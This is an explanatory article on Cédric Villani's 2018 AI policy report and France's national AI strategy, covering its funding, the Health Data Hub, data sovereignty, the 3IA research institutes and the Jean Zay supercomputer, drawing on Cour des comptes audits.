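# The Villani report and France's 2018 "AI for Humanity" strategy

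## The report, the €1.5 billion plan and how the money was spent

The Villani report is a study of artificial intelligence policy that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote for the French Prime Minister in 2017 and 2018. Its full English title is *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence: Towards a French and European Strategy*. On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national plan, AI for Humanity, and promised it €1.5 billion of public money. The plan became the first phase (2018 to 2022) of a national AI strategy that France has since extended twice. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, evaluated the research part of the strategy in April 2023 and the whole strategy in November 2025. Its two evaluations give a fairly detailed account of where the money went.

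### The mission

Villani won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2010 and entered parliament in 2017. He was not an AI researcher. In the foreword to the report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), he admits that he "deeply underestimated" the field as a young mathematician in the 1990s. He says he was later surprised to find AI papers citing his work on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

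Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Villani to work out an AI strategy for France and Europe, and gave him six months, from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Six people worked with him. Marc Schoenauer was a senior researcher at Inria, the national computer science research institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer from the defence procurement agency. The other four, Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin, came from the French Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy.

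The team had only six months, so it drew on work that others had just finished. The government had published the report "France IA" in March 2017, under the minister Axelle Lemaire. Two members of parliament, Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, had written another for OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. The data protection authority, the CNIL, had studied the ethics of algorithms, and the government's employment advisory council had looked at jobs. The team also interviewed hundreds of experts, held an online consultation that drew thousands of contributions, and visited Palo Alto, Beijing, Tel Aviv and several European cities. Two science fiction writers supplied short stories.

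Bertrand Pailhès, the strategy's first coordinator, told parliament that the groundwork of 2017 had let researchers settle early what they needed, whether institutes, funded chairs or computing power (OPECST, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

### What "meaningful" means

In the French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, *sens* means both "meaning" and "direction", but the English "meaningful" conveys only the first. Villani's argument was mostly about direction. He reasoned that countries that led in AI would control systems that everyone else depended on. The United States and China were already ahead, and if foreign companies alone shaped the technology, France and Europe would have to accept those companies' idea of what it is for. He thought this was already happening, and cited the education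 ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from the American company Palantir. He argued that the state had to choose a purpose for AI because markets would not protect political independence.

The Villani report says that AI "is not an end in itself" and that policy should be judged by what the technology does for workers, the environment and equality. Villani also asks that people be able to understand the systems that affect them.

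The report does not quite settle how far the state should steer AI. The introduction calls on the state to give AI a direction, but the chapter on industry says it should provide money, data and room for experiment "without actually steering the movement in any way". These positions are compatible if the state picks the fields and leaves the products to companies, which is roughly what Villani proposes. But that requires an administration that can stick to its choice of fields for years.

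The report has six parts, on data and industry, public research, jobs, ecology, ethics, and inclusion. The first is by far the longest, though Villani insists that all the priorities deserve the same attention. In practice, the parts on jobs, ecology and inclusion received the least follow-up.

On jobs, the report proposed a permanent public laboratory that would forecast changes in work and then test support for the groups most at risk from automation. Villani also questioned how France funds vocational training, which cost €32 billion a year. Firms contribute according to their payroll, so a small company that writes software for self-driving cars could transform a whole industry while paying almost nothing towards retraining the drivers. He suggested negotiating how to share the cost across the entire chain of firms. The report also aimed to triple the number of people trained in AI within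 three years.

Eighteen months later, in September 2019, Pailhès said that work on employment and continuing training was still at the diagnosis stage. The labour ministry and Inria eventually set up a joint laboratory, LaborIA, to study how AI changes work. It was not part of the strategy's budget, but it was close to the first half of Villani's idea.

The ecology part called for a public platform with a simple calculator, so that anyone could compare the environmental footprint of digital products. It also called for the state to open its data on subjects such as weather, farming, energy and biodiversity by 2019, and backed neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain and use less power. At the 2019 hearing, Villani pointed out that nobody had mentioned the environment, which was one of the priorities. Pailhès replied that the ministry had a data strategy but had not yet presented it. One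 tangible result in hardware was the public supercomputer Jean Zay, in service since 2019, which consumes 19 gigawatt-hours a year and recovers about 4 as waste heat, enough to warm the equivalent of 1,000 homes.

To promote inclusion, the report set a target of 40% women among students in digital subjects by 2020, on the reasoning that uniform teams build their own unnoticed biases into software. It also proposed an automated service to guide people through administrative procedures, with human help for those who needed it. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) concludes that measures for the general public were never a priority of the strategy.

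### Macron's speech

Macron announced the plan at the Collège de France in Paris, during a day of debates that also marked the report's publication (Cassard 2019, *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He said the AI revolution "won't happen in 50 or 60 years, it's happening right now" (translated in Digital Watch, *French president launches national AI strategy*). The €1.5 billion was to cover five years, with a further €500 million from private sources, according to Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence*.

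The plan had four strands: research and higher education, open data, support for the economic sectors that AI would affect most, and ethics. Much of this came directly from the Villani report, including the research institutes, the health data hub and the freedom for companies to run experiments under lighter rules. Macron also partly followed the report on privately held data, and hoped for a European debate on "access for general interest purposes to massive private databases", as quoted in PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018).

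The plan also scaled back or dropped other parts of the report. Macron promised to double the number of AI students, whereas Villani had wanted to triple it. Jobs, ecology and inclusion, which made up three of the report's six parts, did not get their own strands in the plan, although the environment remained a priority sector.

The sum looked small next to what the leaders were spending. In 2019 Pailhès himself compared it with press estimates that the Chinese government was investing $13.5 billion over three years. That is $4.5 billion a year, against about €300 million for France. He argued that the €1.5 billion came on top of the laboratories and salaries the state already paid for. Villani argued in the report that France could not match the leaders in every area, so it should avoid "spreading efforts too thinly" and concentrate on four sectors where the public interest was strong and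 the state had a part to play. This is a reasonable response to a limited budget, provided the money is then spent as planned.

### Planned and committed

The Cour des comptes compared the amounts the state planned for the first phase with those it finally committed (formally pledged, whether or not yet paid out). The figures below are the court's, in millions of euros, and the changes are calculated from them.

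| Strand | Planned | Committed | Change | Change in % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI research | 445 | 588 | +143 | +32% |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | −44 | −11% |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 | +50 | +32% |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | −276 | −71% |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 | −128 | −100% |
| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** | **−255** | **−17%** |

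The overall shortfall was moderate, but there was a large shift in how the money was divided. Research rose from 29% of the plan to 46% of the commitments, while the economy strand fell from 26% to 9%. Spending was concentrated on research more than on Villani's four sectors.

Part of the reason is probably that researchers had spent 2017 working out what to ask for, and that Inria was there to run the programme. The economy strand had no such preparation. Ministers presented it only in July 2019, and two months later Pailhès conceded that there was still no major instrument for spreading AI among businesses. One scheme, the "AI Challenges", supported ten companies and seven public bodies with problems they wanted AI to solve. The economy ministry's own evaluation found that these sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested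 whether it was robust enough to use.

The zero for higher education is starker, but France still trained people in AI. The number of AI master's programmes had already grown from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018, driven by students, universities and employers, and the new research institutes also taught. The state, however, failed to add a programme of its own. OPECST's record of the 2019 hearing suggests why. Villani said the government had no effective way to influence university courses, and Pailhès could not say how many students were specialising in AI, because universities are autonomous and nobody counted.

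The armed forces ministry itself managed the €366 million for defence, and the court found that this strand was never really integrated into the strategy. Without it, the civilian plan comes to about €906 million.

In public administration, most of the money went to the health data platform and a call for projects that backed 46 uses of AI in government, at about €80 million each. Officials used the funded projects to reduce errors in traffic fines, identify companies likely to run into difficulty, remove names from court rulings and detect fake online reviews. A separate unit, the Lab IA, helped with 25 experiments. Villani had wanted the state to lead by example and to direct more of public bodies' roughly €70 billion in annual purchases towards innovation. The court called the projects interesting but isolated, and in 2025 it still judged the administration to be behind overall.

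The court marks all these figures as approximate. To get the plan moving quickly, the government drew on existing ministry budgets and investment funds instead of creating a new fund. Many of those funds also paid for things unrelated to AI, so someone had to decide how much of the spending counted towards the plan. No one kept a complete record, and the administrations had great difficulty reconstructing one when the auditors asked for it. The court could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions.

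At the 2019 hearing, Pailhès gave parliament the same €1.5 billion total as the court but a different breakdown. He listed about €700 million for research and training, where the court's planned figures add up to €573 million, and about €290 million for the economy, where the court has €390 million. The plan's reliance on existing budgets also weakens his claim that the €1.5 billion was all additional effort. Some of it was surely new, but the accounts do not show how much.

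### Who was in charge

The report recommended a coordinator working across ministries and a shared centre of about thirty specialists to advise the ministries. France appointed a coordinator, based at first in a digital service attached to the Prime Minister. Pailhès left the post in November 2019, and after a gap of about four months the government moved it to the economy ministry in March 2020. The coordinator's team there was essentially one deputy.

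Pailhès described teams of five to ten people in each of the main ministries concerned, so the total working on AI may well have exceeded thirty, but these teams answered to their own ministers. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in coordinating, funding or carrying out the first phase, some without a clearly defined role. Pailhès tracked their work in a spreadsheet of some sixty lines. Officials gradually stopped updating the progress indicators, and the strategy had no agreed replacements until 2024.

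At the end of the 2019 hearing, Villani concluded that everything was advancing, but at uneven speeds. He said officials tracked amounts, projects and institutions well but did a poor job of tracking people. He also wanted them to compare France's progress with that of its competitors, not just with its own plan, because a country can keep to its timetable and still fall further behind.

### The second and third phases

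The government announced a second phase in November 2021, without evaluating the first, and carried out most of it from 2023. Its aim was to spread AI through the economy. The state again promised €1.5 billion but programmed only €1,055 million, partly because of budget cuts. The arrival of ChatGPT led the government to make generative AI, which the 2021 plan had not foreseen, one of its four priorities. Helping companies adopt AI received €10 million, or 1% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the stated aim. By 30 June 2025, the state had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million.

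Taking both phases together, the court found that about a third of the Villani report's recommendations had still largely not been carried out in 2025. This is a rough count based partly on information from the national coordinator, and the unfinished third includes proposals on which some work had begun.

Macron opened the third phase at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. This phase returns to the problem of getting businesses to adopt AI. Through its *Plan national Osez l'IA*, the French government aims to train millions of employees and place 300 AI experts in the regions. The court wanted firmer management first, and asked the Prime Minister to create a dedicated general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025, seven years after Villani proposed a coordinator and thirty specialists.

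## European sovereignty through shared data and four priority sectors

Data takes up more of the Villani report than any other subject, because the case for digital sovereignty depends on it. Digital sovereignty is the capacity of a state, or of Europe, to make its own choices in digital technology without relying on foreign suppliers. Villani argued for it in four steps:

1. Machine learning depends on data, so access to data shapes who can build AI.
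2. American and Chinese platforms have already won the contest for personal data.
3. The next contest is over data specific to one sector, such as driving records or medical images, and Europe is strong there.
4. The state can get the companies and public bodies that hold this data to pool it.

If these claims are right, Europe can avoid becoming one of the "digital colonies" of the American and Chinese giants without first building its own Google.

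AI depends on data. Software translated French into English much better than into Thai, for instance, because it had fewer French-Thai texts to learn from. There is also good evidence that France was losing personal data to large American platforms, which received almost 80% of visits to the country's 25 most popular sites over one month. Russia and China, by contrast, kept most of their own users' data.

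Europe's strength in sector data is less certain. Villani gave the example of driverless cars. Each manufacturer needs about a year of driving data just to cover the weather, and scenarios from Paris are of little use in Mumbai, so no company can foresee every situation on its own. This is a good reason to share data, but it does not show that Europeans hold more of it. Villani himself said that Uber already had a far larger database of urban traffic than many specialist agencies and city services.

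Getting businesses to pool data is even harder. In a 2017 EU-funded survey, about 90% of businesses said they shared no data with others. Villani attributed this largely to habit and poor organisation, since data costs little to copy and one company can use it without depriving another. But he also called data a major competitive advantage, which gives its holders a sound reason to keep it to themselves.

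### Getting data to circulate

Villani preferred to begin with voluntary sharing. He wanted the state to encourage data commons, in which a community of users shares and governs data. One model was La Fabrique des Mobilités, a French support programme for transport projects, where anyone using the common data had to contribute some. Officials would introduce data holders to start-ups, write standard contracts and act as a trusted third party.

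The state could force holders to open data of public interest if they refused to share it. Villani's examples included footage from motorway cameras, for training driverless cars, and readings from household electricity meters, for predicting demand. Access would go to public authorities alone or to everyone, depending on the case. He decided against a general duty to share. A government mission in 2015 had found no definition of public interest that worked for every sector, and had worried that the internet giants would gain most from open data.

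He also wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining, the use of software to extract knowledge from large collections of documents. A researcher who had paid to read a publisher's articles still needed permission to copy the database for analysis. Britain, Japan and the United States already allowed such copying. France had passed an exception for public research in 2016 but had not issued the decree to apply it. The EU adopted a wider exception in its 2019 copyright directive.

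A more unusual idea relied on the right to portability, which lets people retrieve the personal data they have given to a service. Villani imagined campaigns, similar to blood drives, in which people would donate this data. A mayor could ask residents for their transport app records to improve traffic, or a research institute could ask patients for health data. Companies would have no new obligations, but many people would have to make the effort to take part.

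### Keeping control in Europe

Villani wanted data to circulate more within Europe, with firmer limits on transfers out of it. He opposed trade agreements that would guarantee the free flow of data, because they would stop Europe from restricting transfers. He accepted the Privacy Shield, the agreement that covered many transfers to the United States, only as a stopgap. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020.

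Villani expected data protection law to help European companies too. The GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, took effect two months after the report came out. He wrote that if it had existed twenty years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably have found Europe harder to enter, and European rivals could have used the time to develop.

Later economic studies suggest that the GDPR instead weakened competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising.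 Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that new app entries in Google's store fell by half.

These studies cannot show what would have happened in 1998, when Google was a start-up and strict rules might have slowed it down. But European challengers would also have been small and would have faced the same costs, so the claim looks doubtful.

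Villani also saw public purchasing as a way to support European suppliers. EU rules generally prevent public buyers from favouring them, while the United States favours its own suppliers through the Buy American Act. Villani wanted Europe to allow a preference where foreign competitors had a clear and unfair advantage, which would require negotiation with the other member states. In the meantime, he urged officials to make more use of existing exemptions for research, defence and the vital interests of the state. He suggested that a repository of citizens' health data could qualify as a vital interest.

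He also called for a European cloud, so that companies and public bodies could rent computing power from a European supplier. He did not want each administration to run its own machines, since a specialist would usually be cheaper and more secure. But experts told him that only one European company, the French firm OVH, seemed able to compete internationally. There was more choice by April 2026, when the European Commission awarded a €180 million cloud contract to four European suppliers, including OVHcloud and its French competitor Scaleway, as Marchandon reports.

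### Why these four sectors

Villani chose health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. He looked for sectors where AI could bring large economic and public benefits, where strong companies and public bodies were already active, and where there was some "initial fuel", such as data, expertise or a ready market. He also considered access to money and skilled people, the chance to sell abroad, and whether a technology developed in one field could be used in another.

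The last criterion was that the sector needed a strong push from the state, which ruled out banking and insurance. France was good at both, but private companies were already investing and told the mission they did not want the state involved.

This avoids paying companies for what they would do anyway, but it also steers the policy towards fields where success depends on the administration. The obstacles Villani listed there included ministries badly organised for AI, incompatible systems and officials afraid of losing control of their data. He thought only transport was ready for direct action at European level. National rules on health, defence and energy differed so much that France would have to start at home, without the benefit of Europe's market of almost 500 million people.

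Villani proposed prize challenges, a platform and a sandbox for each sector. The challenges drew on DARPA, the American defence research agency, which held races for driverless vehicles from 2004 with prizes of up to $2 million. DARPA gives independent programme directors three to five years, funds several teams on the same problem and accepts that most may fail. Villani's version would also let a public body write the contest into a procurement contract and then buy the winning product without a new call for tenders.

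A sector platform would give researchers, companies and public bodies controlled access to data, software and computing power in one place. A sandbox would temporarily lift some rules so that a company could test a product in real conditions, such as a drone in restricted airspace, and would help the company meet its remaining obligations. If regulators did not answer an application within three months, the company could go ahead.

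### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub was the most ambitious of the civilian platforms. Parliament created it in July 2019 to give researchers and companies simpler access to health data. Most of the data it needed was already in public hands, since the national health insurance system runs the country's main health database. The state therefore did not have to persuade competing companies to share.

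The government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud as the host in 2019 without a competitive tender, according to PYMNTS. The choice followed Villani's advice to use a specialist but not his advice to use a European one. Ministers said equally capable European alternatives were hard to find.

The objection was that American law can reach data an American company stores abroad. On 13 October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the EU, but that nobody could completely rule out a request from American intelligence services. It called for special precautions, supervised by the data protection authority, the CNIL.

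Late that year the government promised to move the hub to a European host within two years. A deputy's written question to the Assemblée nationale puts the health minister's promise at 18 months. The government missed both deadlines. In January 2022 it also gave up asking the CNIL for permission to hold a copy of the main health database, because it expected a refusal, as the Cour des comptes relates. (Press accounts often say that the CNIL refused.)

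Without that copy, the hub worked more slowly. Each research project needed approval from a scientific and ethics committee and from the CNIL, and then had to wait for the health insurance fund, which was doing the hub's job without extra resources. The process could take more than six months.

The Cour des comptes blames the way the government framed the problem. It says officials concentrated on where to store the data and never weighed the medical and economic benefits of using it against the actual risk, or compared the data with other sensitive data already stored on foreign clouds. The criticism is fair, although the risk to a whole population's medical records is hard to quantify, and public trust matters to a project like this.

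The government launched a tender for a sovereign host on 1 July 2025 and expected the move in summer 2026, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. That date slipped too. On 23 April 2026 the hub announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, after comparing bids against more than 350 technical requirements. The hub said that all the candidates met its needs only in part and that some security features still had to be built, which lends some support to the ministers' excuse of 2020 (Plateforme des données de santé (2026), the hub's French name).

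Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub* notes that Scaleway was then still working towards SecNumCloud, the French security qualification for sensitive public data. Among other things, the qualification requires that foreign law cannot give anyone access to the data.

The hub expects to start managing its own copy of the main database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. In June, Pulse+IT's *France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for replacing Microsoft. On that timetable, the migration would still be in progress in December 2026, six years after the original promise.

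Hospitals have meanwhile built their own data warehouses with €75 million of public money. According to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026), the Cour des comptes acknowledged progress on the warehouses in late November 2026 but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete. The hub may also be losing its place as the single entry point to the university hospitals' warehouses. According to the headline of Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé*, the court has endorsed this change.

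That would be consistent with the court's position a year earlier, when it warned that a centralised health system could soon become obsolete and suggested federated methods. Federated learning trains a model on data at several sites without gathering the records in one place. This would ease the hosting problem, but hospitals would still have to agree on formats and access.

The hub's history is poor evidence that the state can get data pooled. Two of Villani's aims, wide access and European control, hindered each other for years, even though the state already controlled the most important database. Private companies with trade secrets to protect would be harder to bring in.

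### Challenges and grands défis

The "AI Challenges" programme ran about a dozen contests across the four sectors, but its sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten.

A 10% success rate is not bad in itself, and Villani wrote that ambitious projects should not fear one. But he had in mind technically risky projects, while these sponsors had brought practical problems, and the weak point was testing. A serious testing stage might have fixed this, but Villani's purchasing step would not have, because a buyer needs evidence that a product works before signing.

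The government also launched two *grands défis* ("grand challenges") in July 2018. One was meant to improve medical diagnosis with AI, and the other to make AI systems secure and reliable enough to certify.

The medical challenge funded 17 projects, and the Cour des comptes judged the results mixed. Several projects were still open in June 2025, and the largest, run by the federation of medical specialties, had carried out very little of its planned work.

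The challenge on trustworthy AI has produced more. Its main programme, Confiance.ai, put more than a hundred software components online for industrial companies to use, though some are more mature than others and their number is little indication of how many companies rely on them. The challenge also funded Prissma, a programme on the safety of self-driving transport, and an effort to involve French companies in writing international AI standards. It may have produced more partly because engineers could finish this work without patient records or a hospital willing to change its practice.

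Both challenges lost momentum when the people running them left, and monitoring of spending and results became patchy. DARPA also depends heavily on individual directors, but it deliberately keeps their terms short. France seems to have copied DARPA's reliance on individuals without preparing for their departure.

### Defence

The armed forces ministry came closer to a working sector platform. Its ARTEMIS.IA project aims to give it a secure French system for processing very large amounts of data with AI. Early phases tested the technology and brought researchers together with manufacturers. Full development began in 2022, and a first operational version has served military intelligence since 2023, according to the Cour des comptes. The ministry spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects over the 2019–2025 military budget period. With Inria, it also runs a unit that has carried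 out more than 70 projects, nearly all on AI.

Defence had advantages that health lacked. One ministry was both responsible for the project and its customer, and procurement law gives defence buyers more freedom to choose a national supplier. ARTEMIS.IA therefore shows that France could build a sovereign platform when a single ministry was in charge, but it provides little evidence about whether rival companies or independent hospitals will share their data.

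### Chips, computing power and capital

A more basic objection, prompted by generative AI, is that Villani picked the wrong bottleneck. The models behind systems such as ChatGPT learn from enormous collections of general text, much of it from the open internet, and users can apply them in many fields. Building one requires huge numbers of specialised chips and the money to buy them, neither of which a European pool of driving or hospital data provides.

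Villani wrote that Europe was "neither sovereign nor autonomous" across the production chain for computer components, especially advanced processors and memory, and he asked how much effort to put into an industry where catching up looked so difficult. To get around the leaders' advantage, he suggested chips that imitate the brain or calculate inside the memory itself, and a prize for a supercomputer built only with European technology. He pointed out that China had built one of the world's top machines from older generations of chips by improving the overall design.

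Villani underestimated how much computing power AI would need. He wrote that projects requiring thousands of graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI, were "quite rare" and that most needed only dozens. That was reasonable in 2018, but such large projects later became central to the industry. Even the 2021 plan for the second phase missed generative AI. When the technology took off, France appeared to depend almost entirely on foreign suppliers for it, according to the Cour des comptes.

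Researchers had already trained the BLOOM language model on France's public supercomputer Jean Zay, with performance similar to GPT-3, but nobody assembled the companies and money to turn it into a product. At the start of 2023, France had one company working on language models. Within months it had about ten, and French AI start-ups of all kinds raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The EU is still far behind in infrastructure. The court cites figures of 54 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States, 32 in China and 12 in the EU.

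In Villani's defence, the Cour des comptes still ranked data among five critical challenges for French AI policy in 2025. It argued that data keeps its value over the long term, while algorithms and computing equipment change. Adapting a general model to French medicine still requires good French medical records, which general text from the internet cannot replace.

But electronic components are on the same list, and the court considers it unrealistic to try to catch up with the makers of graphics processors. It recommends targeting particular parts of the supply chain where Europe has an advantage, which is close to what Villani proposed. It also recognises that sovereignty can conflict with what companies want, a problem Villani mostly passed over. Companies want the most capable and least risky AI they can buy, and that often comes from an American cloud provider. Better access to data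 would make European AI more useful, but it would not by itself end Europe's dependence on foreign chips and cloud providers.

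## The 3IA institutes and the attempt to keep researchers in France

Villani counted scientific training among France's few strengths in AI, but the country had difficulty keeping the people it trained. His best-known example was Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of deep learning (many-layered neural networks that learn from data), who had worked in the United States for years and split his time between New York University and Facebook. Villani wrote that companies, many of them foreign, were hiring researchers away from state laboratories every week.

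Some of these researchers left the country, while others stayed but moved to private companies. Facebook was enlarging its laboratory in Paris and Google was opening one there. Villani welcomed both as signs that France was attractive, but worried that they would take too many researchers from the universities. A researcher who joins a company in Paris may still be useful to France. For example, three former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral AI, the best-known French maker of language models, in 2023. But the university loses a teacher, and master's courses in AI were already turning away good students because their lecture halls were full.

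Low pay was part of the problem. After eight years of higher education, a new public researcher earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Villani rejected the common argument that public research made up for low pay by offering more freedom. He thought the big company laboratories gave their staff real freedom, while public researchers spent much of their time applying for grants they rarely got. Only about 12% of applications to the national research agency, the ANR, succeeded in 2016 and 2017.

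French expertise was also scattered among universities and large national bodies such as Inria, the CNRS (the national centre for scientific research) and the CEA (the atomic energy commission, which also works on digital technology). Villani found the system weakest in work between disciplines and between universities and industry. He argued that a country could have excellent mathematicians and doctors and still have nobody able to do serious work on medical AI.

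### A free zone for researchers

Villani's main proposal for keeping researchers in France was a national network of four to six Interdisciplinary Institutes for Artificial Intelligence, or 3IA institutes. One model was Canada, which had 36 million people and was putting 125 million Canadian dollars (about €80 million) into a strategy built around institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton.

Villani wanted the institutes to be "free zones" with far less paperwork. They would hire and buy with the flexibility of a private association or foundation. Researchers would make purchases by card, administrators would check travel expenses afterwards, and a contract with a company might take a week to arrange. Foreign recruits would get help with residence permits, housing, schools and jobs for their partners.

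Researchers could join on four different terms:

- Fellows would work there full-time, with a budget for a team of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.
- Associate fellows would keep their existing post and work at the institute part-time, with extra pay and a smaller team.
- Affiliated researchers would hold a permanent post elsewhere and take part in seminars and discussions.
- Visitors would come for three months to a year.

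Companies would have a similar choice. A permanent member would pay an annual fee based on its means and could place its engineers at the institute. An affiliated member would pay less and bring its problems to seminars, an arrangement Villani had seen at the Technion, a university in Israel. Others could buy a few hours of advice, and entrepreneurs could come as guests to test an idea.

Full-time researchers at the institutes would also teach one or two modules a year to ease the shortage of courses. An independent international jury would choose the sites. The state would then match what companies paid and provide basic funding for at least seven years.

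Villani asked the institutes to work not only on deep learning but also on less fashionable fields, such as knowledge representation (ways of writing facts and rules so that a computer can reason with them) and game theory. The technology giants were neglecting these fields, and the next breakthrough might come from one of them. This was a sensible bet for a country that could not outspend its rivals, but it could succeed only if progress in deep learning stalled, which did not happen.

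Alongside the institutes, Villani proposed at least doubling starting salaries in public research and building a supercomputer for AI. He also aimed to triple AI training by adding AI to existing mathematics and computing degrees, creating joint degrees with subjects such as law, and training technicians to bachelor's level. He warned that this would need extra money.

### Four institutes and 150 chairs

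The ANR opened a competition in July 2018, and in April 2019 an international jury chose four institutes. Each was organised around chairs, grants that fund a researcher's work and usually a small team. PRAIRIE in Paris had 48 chairs, 3IA Côte d'Azur in and around Nice had 47, MIAI in Grenoble had 31 and ANITI in Toulouse had 24.

The state signed agreements with the 3IA institutes in summer 2020, and the Cour des comptes dates their effective start to 2021. The Côte d'Azur institute dates its own start to September 2019, presumably because it began work before its agreement was signed. Even that was nearly a year and a half after Macron's speech.

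Inria, which coordinated the research programme, estimates that over four years the network and its partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Many of the 500 researchers already worked at the host universities, so that figure is little help in estimating how many France would otherwise have lost.

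Only 8% of the chairs, about 12 out of 150, were international. The court concluded that recruitment from abroad, including through the Choose France scheme, had fallen short of its ambitions. Some of those involved blamed uncompetitive salaries and a lack of help with settling in, both of which Villani had asked the government to fix.

The court also criticised the jury's choice of sites, which it thought gave more weight to the projects on paper than to the strength of the universities behind them, and passed over major institutions such as Paris-Saclay. Villani had noted in 2018 that Paris-Saclay's DATAIA institute already met nearly all the criteria for a 3IA. The institutes were meant to last, and research plans written in 2018 risked being out of date by the time work started. Judging projects does give smaller universities a fair chance, though, and Nice might not have won otherwise.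 In 2020 the state partly made up for the omission of major institutions by funding 43 more chairs, many of them at Paris-Saclay and two other Paris centres without a 3IA label.

The more serious weakness was funding, which ran for four years instead of Villani's seven. In April 2023 the deputy Philippe Pradal told the government, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, that the institute in his region did not know what would happen to it after December. An international jury had reviewed the institutes favourably in 2022 and recommended larger budgets. Yet the Côte d'Azur institute could not promise posts to researchers or reassure the companies on which a third of its budget of about €51.5 million depended. The government replied that funding would continue without a break, but could not yet say how.

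The court's overall judgement was still favourable. In its 2023 evaluation, it said that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind, and that the institutes had begun to organise a field France had not previously treated as a discipline of its own. The first claim is harder to accept, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, and the rankings are ambiguous evidence. France rose from fifth to third in the world for research, training and infrastructure between 2021 and 2023 in a Stanford University ranking, and from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index between 2024 and 2025. The institutes are unlikely to explain much of the later rise, since they need three years or more to train a doctoral student.

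### Pay after the 2020 research law

France did not double starting pay. A research law passed in December 2020 raised pay across all disciplines, and the government promised that new permanent researchers and lecturers would earn at least twice the minimum wage. Doubling Villani's figure for starting pay would have meant about 3.4 times the minimum wage. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale later heard that bonuses for researchers and lecturers had risen by about €92 million in 2023, and that the new junior professor chairs were proving a success.

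Villani had not costed his proposal. He described the budget for his whole research chapter as "very modest", which is hard to believe if he meant to double salaries in every discipline. Restricting the raise to AI would have been cheaper, but a new AI researcher would have earned twice as much as a new physicist in the same laboratory. The chairs offered a way around this choice, because they could top up the pay of selected researchers without changing the civil service scale. They did not help the many young graduates deciding whether to enter public research. In 2025 the court still described private-sector pay as a serious obstacle to recruiting academics in AI.

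### Jean Zay and BLOOM

France followed the proposal for a supercomputer more closely than any other. The supercomputer, Jean Zay, opened at Paris-Saclay in 2019. The CNRS runs it for GENCI, the national high-performance computing body, which Villani had suggested as a manager. He wanted access to be free for researchers and their industrial partners, and most users pay nothing because the machine is free for open research. A team of engineers helps users adapt their programs.

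When Jean Zay opened in 2019, it could perform 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations a second. Summit, in the United States, could already perform 200. Extensions raised Jean Zay's capacity to 37 petaflop/s in 2022 and then to 126, with the last extension costing €45 million. This is an eightfold increase, but still less than Summit's capacity in 2019. Demand for the enlarged machine is more than five times what it can supply.

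In late 2025 the plan was to build a much larger French machine, Alice Recoque, by the end of 2026. It would be an exascale computer, capable of at least 1,000 petaflop/s. France also won European funding in March 2025 for AI Factory France, which GENCI's *2025 année charnière* presents as a single entry point for computing power, training and expert help.

Jean Zay's best-known result is BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by an international research collaboration called BigScience. The court considers BLOOM a scientific success and calls GPT-3 its contemporary, though OpenAI had presented GPT-3 two years earlier. Nobody turned BLOOM into a product, and the court blames weak management of the project for the lack of a French competitor to ChatGPT.

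That is probably only part of the explanation. ChatGPT was built on a stronger model than the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it further with human feedback to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A French consortium would have needed more research and computing before it had a product to sell.

Research priorities did not help either. In late 2021 officials and scientists began designing a €73 million national programme for fundamental AI research, and after wide consultation they left generative AI off the list of priorities. They chose low-energy AI, AI that runs inside devices, trustworthy AI and the mathematics behind the field. This was close to Villani's advice to look for areas the giants had missed. The programme has produced good science, with nearly 90 papers accepted at conferences, two-thirds of them at leading ones. But it also spread France's effort across several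 areas just as generative AI was advancing faster than the rest.

Inria has had more success with scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that the court describes as the most widely used in the world. The state is putting €8 million into developing it and related software, partly through a start-up called Probabl. Scikit-learn already had a huge number of users, so Probabl starts with existing demand.

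### From institutes to IA Clusters

The second phase of the national strategy replaced the 3IA label with a larger programme, the IA Clusters. The new programme treated the four institutes and the centres that had not held the label equally, as the court had recommended in 2023.

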